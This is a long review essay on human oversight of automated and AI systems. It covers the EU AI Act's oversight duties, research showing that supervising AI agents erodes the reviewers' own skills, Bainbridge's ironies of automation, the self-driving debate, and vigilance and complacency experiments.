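Article 14 mainly requires that overseers be given the means to act. It does not set a share of errors that they must catch. The European Commission's *Article 26* text separately requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

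Article 14 does not prescribe a level of automation. A system that waits for approval could comply, as could one that acts while a person watches, but not one at level 10, which acts without any human involvement. The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It keeps AI advisory by barring anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

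The item about automation bias is the weakest on the list. An overseer can know that people tend to follow machines and still follow this one, particularly at the end of a long shift.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an amending law called the AI Omnibus delayed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on July 27. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the delay covers the whole block of rules that includes Article 14.

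The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it relaxed a more general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that people who operate AI for them understood it well enough. Now companies only have to help them develop that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level.

### How supervision can wear down the supervisor

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) want people to oversee agents, but they argue that doing so erodes the abilities that oversight requires. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh also worked on the 2025 paper, so this challenge comes from researchers who support human oversight.

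A programmer who supervises a coding agent may find that it produces plans, reasoning, commands and code faster than she can read them. She may then start to take shortcuts, such as reading the plan and assuming the agent will follow it, or accepting code because it passes automatic tests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research that found both habits among experienced developers. The shortcuts usually work, so she has little reason to stop. Meanwhile, she writes less code herself and may gradually get worse at recognising a bad design, so she is out of practice when the agent makes an unusual mistake and she has to step in.

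The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moments when they have to intervene. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that someone who learns a trade with an AI agent may never acquire the skill.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, though it does not demonstrate it in a working product. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on what users approve. A tired user approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next reviewer even less critical.

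If they are right, graduated supervision, such as Microsoft's trial period for its Azure agent, has a serious problem, because a record of steady approval may only mean that the reviewer has stopped reading. If the agent gains authority because of that record, the reviewer gets even less practice.

Human oversight can also fail when AI only gives advice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list anchoring as one cause of poor oversight, meaning that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis first faces the same problem as a programmer who reads a proposed change.

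Their evidence for skill loss is uneven. Some comes from research on automation and on developers who use coding agents, but some is much less direct, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, or complaints on a blog and Reddit. Studies that measure skill loss directly would be a better test.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This shows that supervising an agent is harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but argue that an explanation can be wrong or become an anchor, and that no interface removes the fatigue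 of a long session. They also do not accept that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because if developers align a system by training it on human ratings, tired raters will pass on their carelessness.

### The remedies

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose six groups of remedies. The agent's developer would have to build some of them, and the organisation using the agent would be responsible for the rest.

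- **Deliberate friction.** Reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation. Before a serious action, the software may ask what evidence would change their mind.
- **Fewer, better decisions.** The agent works within written limits, finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. Software first checks anything that needs no judgment.
- **Monitoring the reviewer.** The organisation looks for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It can also plant known errors, and give a reviewer who misses them a break, another task or retraining.
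- **Training and skill practice.** People regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also learn what errors to expect and how to notice when their own attention is slipping.
- **Breaks and rotation.** People take enforced breaks, share long jobs in shifts, and move between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.
- **Better-designed roles.** Reviewers know the subject, do not profit from an approval, and have no output targets that punish careful work.

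Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi tested none of these proposals themselves. Friction has some experimental support from research on AI-assisted decision-making, but they acknowledge that users may dislike the designs that reduce over-reliance. Tracking acceptance rates comes from research on doctors who tire of repeated software alerts. That research supports the diagnosis of fatigue but doesn't show that tracking helps. Two of the monitoring ideas are new: checking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires. For rotation and skill practice, the paper offers reasons and related literature but no trial with people who supervise agents.

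The remedies also have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the data to judge their performance. Reviewers may also learn to satisfy the measure by leaving a page open for two minutes without reading it. Skill practice takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. A programmer who works unaided one day a week gives up a fifth of the agent's help.

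Some remedies also depend on others. If an agent sends forty approval prompts an hour, adding a thoughtful question to each would make the job unbearable, so the number of prompts has to fall before the questions can help. Breaks, rotation, planted errors and later audits are good candidates for early trials because they do not rely on tired people to notice that they are tired.

### What both positions assume about people

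Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person relies on the AI when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either would alone. Both positions in this debate depend on claims about how effective oversight is in these ways.

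Human decision and human supervision both assume that people notice errors. If the AI only advises, the person has to spot a bad recommendation. If the person approves the AI's actions, they have to spot a bad action among many good ones. Researchers can test this by slipping harmful requests in among ordinary approval prompts. If the person monitors the AI, they may have to watch for hours before an error appears.

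When a system can proceed without a person's answer, supervised action also depends on people being able to intervene in time. The person monitoring the system must understand the situation, decide and act before the damage becomes permanent, and must still be able to do the job by hand.

Finally, both positions assume that the person improves the outcome, which is harder than catching some errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the mistakes but also wrongly overrides 1% of the good decisions. The reviewer removes 10 errors and adds about 10, so the total stays at about 20. If a better AI gets only 10 wrong and the reviewer performs as before, the reviewer removes 5 errors and again adds about 10, leaving about 15, which is worse than the AI alone. Experiments can test whether real reviewers do better than this, including clinical trials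 that compare doctors using AI with the AI alone.

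## The case for skipping the supervised middle, and the case for dropping the scale

Proponents of two other positions reject the choice between human decision and human supervision. Some argue that supervised action is the worst place to stop because it gives people a job they do badly, so developers should go straight to full delegation. Others argue that a single scale misleads designers about what they are choosing.

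### Bainbridge's premises

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where a computer ran the process and an operator had to take over in abnormal conditions. Her argument has six premises:

1. The operator gets the leftovers. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible, and the operator keeps an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate.
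2. One leftover task is watching the automation, and people cannot do that for long. Bainbridge took from early vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
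3. Skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too.
4. The operator lacks a current picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone whom an alarm has just called in has to act without that.
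5. The call comes at a bad moment. Something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average and less other work.
6. The operator cannot check a better decision-maker. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task which only someone already in control of the plant could do.

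Since rarer failures mean less practice, Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training.

The sixth premise is too strong as a general claim. An engineer can see that payments are going through again without following every step of a checkout agent's reasoning. Checking a result is often much easier than producing it. The premise holds better when the result appears too late to correct or the person has no independent way to judge it.

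Bainbridge expected human operators to stay involved, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Her remedies included automation that fails obviously, a short period of manual control in every shift, and computers that decide slowly enough for the operator to follow, even if that makes them less efficient. She made an exception for failures that unfold within seconds, which need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

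Part of this argument also applies to advisory tools. Bainbridge wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking.

### Why Google gave up on the attentive driver

In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) summarised a paper he wrote with Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins that applied the argument to cars. Norman thinks automation is most dangerous when the machine does most of the job. American roads had about one death per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014, so the driver of a partly automated car will almost never have to do anything, and then may have only a fraction of a second to react. Norman estimates that a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice and understand a problem. At 60 miles an hour, or about 90 feet per second, the car would travel at least 900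 feet in that time. Airline pilots can take minutes to do the same, but they have that long at cruising altitude and are much better trained.

The three researchers' diagnosis is compatible with different remedies. Norman had called for automation "sooner, not later" in the title of a 2015 article. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (2019), Casner and Hutchins instead worked towards minimum training standards for drivers of partly automated cars.

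Google chose to skip the middle after trying it. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), from the Google project that became Waymo, describes a trial that began in autumn 2012. Employees from outside the project drove a Lexus to the freeway, settled into a lane and switched on the self-driving feature. They reported less tiring commutes. They had promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew a camera was recording them, but many stopped paying attention. One turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for a laptop on the back seat so he could charge his phone. Google considered features to keep drivers engaged, then decided to develop cars that need no human intervention.

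In his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, the project's leader, Chris Urmson, concluded that "the better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver is going to get". He said that expecting driver assistance to turn gradually into self-driving was like expecting to fly by practising jumps.

He also gave a technical reason. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb might be about to step out. An assistance system cannot brake on that possibility alone, because drivers would not tolerate a car that kept braking for nothing. A self-driving car can slow down, take a better look and then decide. Its developers are therefore solving a different problem, and improving an assistance system does not automatically lead to a self-driving car.

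Another of his comparisons is weaker. American drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles, while a self-driving car makes about 1,000 decisions per mile. Multiplying these figures implies that the car would have to make 100 million correct decisions in a row to match human drivers. But a car that misjudges something for a tenth of a second can often correct itself at the next decision, so it does not need that many perfect decisions in a row.

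Google also wanted to carry people who cannot drive. A supervised car is no use to a blind passenger, however well the supervision works.

The trial is good evidence that drivers stop paying attention even when they have promised to pay attention and know someone can see them. It is weaker evidence about safety, since Google's account gives no crash rate and no comparison with the same people driving by hand. Not everyone drew Google's conclusion. On the podcast 99% Invisible, Urmson said a steering wheel implies that the person should do something with it, while Nadine Sarter, who studies how people work with automation, still wanted a driver in the car.

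### What skipping the middle gives up

Tesla took the other route, which Nextgov's *Two Big Questions for Elon Musk* (2016) describes as starting with a car that needs a driver and adding automation piece by piece. In its 2016 master plan, Tesla argued that partial autonomy, "when used correctly", was already much safer than a person driving alone, and that holding it back for fear of bad press or legal liability would be "morally reprehensible".

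Another argument in the plan is based on how quickly customers' cars accumulate miles. Tesla expected regulators around the world to require about 6 billion miles of driving before approving true self-driving, and its customers' cars were adding just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, they would take about five and a half years to drive 6 billion miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 300 miles a day, would take more than 500 years.

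The weak point is the condition "when used correctly", because Google's volunteers did not use the system correctly. Supervised miles are also imperfect evidence for unsupervised driving. They show where drivers stepped in, but a mile may have been uneventful partly because of the driver.

A car can still become safer overall as its driver becomes less attentive. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 100 trips and its driver catches 80% of them, so one trip in 500 goes wrong. An improved system errs once in 10,000 trips, but its bored driver catches only 20% of the errors, so one trip in 12,500 goes wrong. That is 25 times safer. To show that supervised automation is dangerous, critics must point either to a system that is good enough to lull the driver but still worse than an attentive person, or to a fully delegated alternative that is available.

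Some benefits that people credit to the middle do not depend on supervised action. Urmson conceded that driver assistance could save many lives in the meantime. He gave the example of automatic braking that prevents half of the accidents human drivers fail to avoid, which would mean about 17,000 fewer deaths a year in the United States. The person still drives, and the system brakes when the person fails to, so nobody has to monitor the machine. A developer could sell automatic braking and still refuse to sell a car that steers itself while the driver monitors it.

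Carmakers have not settled on one approach. Ford said in 2016 that it would skip level 3 and have level 4 cars in commercial service by 2021, according to Carscoops. It now plans to sell level 3, on certain highways, from 2028, according to Claims Journal's *Ford Will Offer Its First Eyes-Off Driver-Assistance System in 2028* (2026). Transport Topics' *Ford Hints at Robotaxis With Plans for Eyes-Off-Road Tech* reports an executive's view that this could lead the company into robotaxis, which is again the argument from experience. BMW has moved down the scale. S&P Global Mobility (2026) refers to its "former" level 3 system and describes a supervised one that allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the cost. These choices reflect cost and timing more than safety. Waymo eventually put driverless cars on the road, so the direct route was possible, at least for a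 company that could wait.

With AI agents, developers can gain some of the experience without a human supervisor. If a copy of the shop resembles the real one closely enough, they can run a checkout agent against it a thousand times and count the bad repairs. Some developers have also begun to replace the supervisor's approval prompts with an automated check.

### Two dimensions instead of one

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the scale that all these arguments take for granted. On the ten-level list, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, treats the two as separate dimensions, each of which can be high or low:

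| | Low automation | High automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking | Complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

The top right, where human control and automation are both high, is often the goal. One of Shneiderman's examples of automation that gives people finer control is a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. That combination doesn't suit every task, because an airbag has no time to consult anyone and pianists want to play the piano themselves. A task can also move from the top right to the bottom right as engineers standardise its conditions, as they did with lift shafts.

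Designers can go too far with either automation or human control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the airflow, the manual did not mention MCAS, and Boeing did not train pilots to switch to manual override. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple block would prevent. On jet aircraft, an interlock stops the pilot from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

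Both dimensions can be high because they usually concern different things. A phone camera sets focus and exposure by itself, while the person decides what to photograph and whether to keep the picture. The trade-off returns for any single action, however, because an agent either waits for an answer before sending an email or sends it without waiting. The two-dimensional picture helps a designer look for ways to give people control over goals, limits and reversal, but the designer still has to choose between requiring approval and allowing a veto.

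Shneiderman is also a little unfair in his treatment of the four-function model by Parasuraman and colleagues. He grants that the four functions refine the scale but thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal. However, the model includes criteria for choosing a level of automation, and these can favour a low one.

### Starting from what people and machines need from each other

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and their co-authors object that the usual ways of dividing work between people and robots, including supervisory control, all use levels of autonomy as the benchmark for deciding who does what. Their alternative, coactive design, has designers start with interdependence, meaning how each party's work depends on the other's.

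Suppose the bank that processes the payments is at fault in the checkout agent example. A designer who thinks in levels asks whether the agent or the engineer should choose the repair, while one who starts from interdependence asks what each lacks that the other can supply. The engineer can phone the bank, whose systems the agent cannot see. The agent can list the causes it never examined, which a confident diagnosis would not reveal to the engineer. The resulting design shows the unchecked causes next to the proposed rollback and lets the engineer add what the bank said. Both features make it more likely that someone finds the real fault, without changing the agent's level.

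In later work on coactive design, Johnson and several of the same colleagues identified three properties that such support needs. Each party must be able to see what the other is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and influence it (directability). An approval prompt provides crude directability and often very little observability or predictability.

Shneiderman rejects one part of this, the idea that designers should think of computers as teammates or "co-active partners", because he wants responsibility to stay clearly with people. The disagreement matters less for the checkout screen than it sounds, because an engineer can depend on an agent's list of unchecked causes without thinking of the agent as a colleague.

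The drawback of interdependence is that designers have to work through the task step by step for each new application, and the result is hard to compare with anyone else's.

### The Pentagon's advisers against levels

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The Board, a committee of outside advisers, also thought the military underused proven autonomous functions, such as automated take-off and landing, or automatic return to base when a drone loses its radio link.

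Its task force had read many department-funded studies of levels and found them of little help to designers. Each part of a mission can have its own division of work between person and machine, as can each of the four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues. A drone might hold its course by itself while a person studies the video and a planning program proposes the next route, so no single level describes the aircraft. The division also changes between take-off, the main task and landing.

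The Board objected most to the use of levels as a development roadmap, with each higher level counted as progress. Programmes then built the functions a level required without asking what combination of person and machine would do the job. The Board blamed this habit for brittle designs that needed extra staff to make up for their shortcomings. It thought people had misread Sheridan, whose levels gave engineers a vocabulary for the state of the interaction at a given moment.

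The Board proposed replacing levels with three questions about each design: which users it serves, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how the division of work changes over the mission; and what the design trades away. For example, a route planner that finds the best path in expected conditions may cope badly with a surprise. The questions are sensible, but the Board offered its framework as a starting point and had no results showing that it produces better systems.

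### Shifting authority during the task

Adaptive automation is meant to address the objection that one level cannot suit a whole task. It changes the division of authority as the work goes on, for instance when the person becomes overloaded. The idea is older than the Board's criticism. Bainbridge describes a 1979 study by Chu and Rouse in which the computer took over some decisions once enough other tasks were waiting. The threshold was one task if the person was steering by hand and three if an autopilot was on.

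Some early results favoured the approach. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. That suggests giving the machine more to do when the workload is high.

But people do not always want that. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that people let the computer assign most of the work when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. An adaptive system that takes over when loads are heavy would do so just when the person wants control back. The person also always has to know which tasks the computer has taken, and needs time to switch from monitoring to controlling. Every shift of authority is a handoff, so a system that frequently adapts creates more of the handoffs that worry Bainbridge and Norman.

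Johnson and colleagues include adaptive automation among the approaches that still depend on levels. It moves the system up and down the scale more cleverly, but it is still more about who does the task than about what each party needs from the other.

### What levels are still good for

The case for levels is strongest where people must know their duties in advance. A person in a car needs to know before setting off whether sleeping is allowed, so "it depends on the interaction" is not a usable answer. Regulators also need categories. According to S&P Global Mobility, Geely and other Chinese carmakers have obtained approval under a UN regulation for driver control assistance systems, a category that covers supervised driving. The firm also uses levels to compare the market and forecast sales, which would be difficult if every car needed a separate interdependence analysis.

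Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, reject even this use and call the driving levels a liability for design and regulation. Level 3 partly supports their view, since it assigns the person a duty that may be impossible to perform. But a regulator can ban one level and still use the scale.

Automation researchers are divided too. EE World summarises a special issue of a human factors journal in which David Kaber examined the levels and others replied. Kaber noted criticisms of the levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. Sheridan doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science, and expected it to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone has the human performance data needed to predict results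 from a system's level.

That last doubt matters to anyone who picks a level and assumes that a certain standard of safety comes with it. It doesn't affect the use of levels to assign duties, because "the driver must watch the road" is a clear rule whether or not drivers obey it.

### Where the four positions make different predictions

Much of this dispute is about facts. Each position implies something about how people and machines perform, and some results would count heavily against it:

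| Position | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep AI advisory where the stakes are high | A person who decides with AI's help avoids serious errors that the AI alone would make | The AI alone does as well as the person with AI, or better |
| Let AI act under supervision | People who see only a few risky actions catch most of the bad ones and step in soon enough | Trained reviewers with few prompts still miss planted errors |
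| Skip the middle | Supervisors get worse as the system gets better, and a machine with its own fallback does better in a limited domain than one that relies on a supervisor | Supervised systems cause less serious harm than unsupervised ones doing the same work |
| Drop the scale | Two designs at the same level can differ more than one design at two levels | The level alone predicts performance well across many designs |

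The predictions can all come true for different tasks. The first and third positions conflict directly only on tasks that allow time for human judgment and that the machine already does well, such as reading scans.

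## Can people keep watch over automation that rarely fails?

Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch an uneventful display for much more than half an hour goes back to research on British radar operators. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why the operators missed signals, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple laboratory version of their job.

### The vigilance decrement

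In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, volunteers sat alone for two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Most of the decline in detection came early, and people still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps at the end.

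Psychologists still disagree about why people's performance falls as they keep watch. Some think watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than the brain restores it. People do rate these dull tasks as demanding and stressful, and their performance falls faster when signals are faint or events come quickly. Others blame underload, where so little happens that people start to respond without thinking or their minds wander. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) combined parts of these theories and proposed that the amount of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose control over it, so more of it goes to their own thoughts.

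If people miss signals because they are exhausted, they need rest or an easier display, but if they are underloaded, they need more to do. Mackworth found that a telephone message in the middle of the watch brought detection back up. A simple exhaustion theory doesn't easily explain this, because the call gave the volunteer almost no rest.

But extra work can also make people worse at catching automation's failures. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic for an hour and a half, with software that helped to prevent collisions but sometimes missed one. The students rated their workload every three minutes on a ten-point scale. For each point above a student's own average, the odds of catching the software's next miss fell by a factor of about 1.75. Mackworth's volunteers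 had one monotonous job and these students had several, so a remedy for one group could easily harm the other.

### Why people miss rare targets

Tiredness is probably only part of the explanation. As a watch goes on, people also learn how rarely signals come and become less willing to report one.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. Their volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They had got used to answering "nothing there" and gave up the search sooner. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people could tell rare targets from clutter as well as common ones, but wanted more evidence before they said yes.

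Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, explains why this is a natural thing to do. Suppose that each picture gives the searcher some amount of evidence. It averages 0 for harmless pictures and 2 for pictures with a target, and varies around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The searcher says "target" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. If *p* is the share of pictures with a target, the cut-off that produces the fewest errors is

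1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) / *p*)

At *p* = 50% the cut-off is 1, and the searcher misses 16% of targets. At *p* = 1% it rises to about 3.3, and the searcher misses 90%. So missing most rare targets is the best policy for someone who minds a false alarm as much as a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best cut-off at 1% returns to 1. But searchers then have to act on consequences they almost never experience, even though they see all day that targets are rare.

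The effect also occurs among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known outcomes to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a set where half the women had cancer.

This is a problem for supervised action. When developers halve a system's error rate, the supervisor will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors because they are rarer.

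### Complacency

In a study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers flew a simple flight simulation in which they steered, managed fuel and monitored an automatic system that corrected engine faults. For some volunteers, the system corrected a constant share of faults, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers noticed about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when it varied.

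In a second experiment the volunteers only had to monitor, and they caught most of the failures. Complacency therefore has a different cause from the vigilance decrement. People with several tasks shift attention away from the one that seems to run without them. Consistent with this, the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that drivers using automation have worse situation awareness than in manual driving when they take up other tasks.

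The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling this complacency. Checking a reliable gauge less often is sensible, and someone who checks it as often as they should will still miss some failures. To show that people checked too little, an experimenter has to work out how often an ideal monitor would have checked. This is a fair objection to blaming the volunteers, but the missed faults are still a problem for a designer who was counting on them to catch those faults.

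Even the more reliable automation in this experiment failed about once every five minutes, far more often than a modern autopilot does. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People were less likely to notice the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than if it came in the first ten.

### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

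*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a camera that makes drivers look back at the road when they look away solves the problem of monitoring. The 106 participants were Volvo Cars employees, none of whom developed driving automation or worked as test drivers. On a test track, each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved round an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it.

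In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. More than a third looked away from the road or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself for this group.

For the other 76 drivers it did not. All of them got a warning if they looked away for too long, and 60 also had half an hour of training, which explained that the car could not detect objects on the road. Half of those 60 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle. Of the 30 who got the hands-on-wheel reminders, nine crashed, and seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel.

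In the second experiment, all five drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. One had been about to steer round the bag but thought the car would do it. Across the second and third experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the rest. Half an hour of smooth driving had apparently influenced those who crashed more than their training had.

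Victor and colleagues explain this as a failure of expectation. Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2017) set out the underlying theory in *Great expectations*, that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to keep its prediction errors small. A driver who sees an obstacle but expects the car to brake isn't alarmed, because nothing has contradicted that prediction yet. It is proved wrong only when the car fails to brake, and by then there may be no time left to react.

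Looking at the road still mattered. In the third experiment, 38% of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so some may have used trust to explain a crash that had another cause. A few also said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, a reasonable belief on a test track with a safety driver in the car. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen on a road.

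The track experiments also had no group that drove by hand. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study that had one, found that drivers began to avoid hazards significantly later with the automation on.

Victor and colleagues established that a camera can show where a driver is looking but not whether the driver intends to act. Similarly, an engineer may read every word of the checkout agent's proposed rollback and still assume that the agent has checked the order database.

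### Does more automation make failures worse?

Someone choosing a level of automation needs to know whether people recover worse from a failure when the machine was doing more. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tried to answer this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as higher if the machine did more within one of the four functions, or if it took over a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

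Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if performance always improves as automation increases, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no relation. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation failed, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Workload had a weak tendency to fall (−0.24). They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

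The trade-off looked much steeper in the experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a tau of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is now used to argue for leaving the choice of action to people. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery from a breakdown, and Manzey and Onnasch were among the researchers on both. Tau also ignores the size of an effect, so a consistent one-second delay counts as much as a consistent failure with disastrous results.

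Other experiments give the boundary some support. In a simulated combat task, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with a version in which the computer found and identified the target and the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots using the partial version responded faster on a monitoring task. In the air traffic experiment, half the students used software that highlighted aircraft on converging paths, and half used software that moved the aircraft itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to step in, but Griffiths and colleagues found no significant difference in how many of the missed conflicts the two groups resolved.

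#### The nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same prediction with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with computer support that ranged from none to highly automated. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

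An earlier paper, Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, points out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. In one of those four, military personnel did a job outside their expertise. Another, with air traffic controllers, found no effect of automation on anything it measured. It was the only one of the four that tested recovery from a breakdown, so together they provide very little evidence about recovery either way.

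Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised several objections in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most serious is that the automation in the nuclear study never failed. A valve in the plant did not close, but the computerised procedures kept working. More help from a working system should make a broken valve easier to deal with, so the lack of harm is not surprising. They argued that a proper test would have the procedure system stop working, recommend a wrong step or leave out something critical.

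They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A different study of nuclear procedures, by Tao, suggests that the choice of measure could matter. It compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that operators with high automation performed well and had less mental work but had lower situation awareness.

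When asked about problems with being out of the loop, the nuclear crews reported more difficulty as automation increased, which supports the lumberjack effect. The trend was statistically significant, and Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list it as support for the model they were arguing against. The same slides describe an earlier simulator experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. Most of the participants in that experiment were engineers working alone, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the measures may not have been sensitive enough.

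In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant, and picked out 17 probable cases for experts to examine. They did not find the loss of performance they had expected.

| Study | People | What failed | Effect of more automation on recovery |
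| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onnasch and colleagues | Mostly students | The automation broke down completely | Worse |
| Griffiths and colleagues | Students | The automation missed 6 of 30 conflicts | Slower, no clear change in accuracy |
| Jamieson and Skraaning | Licensed nuclear crews | A valve in the plant | None detected |

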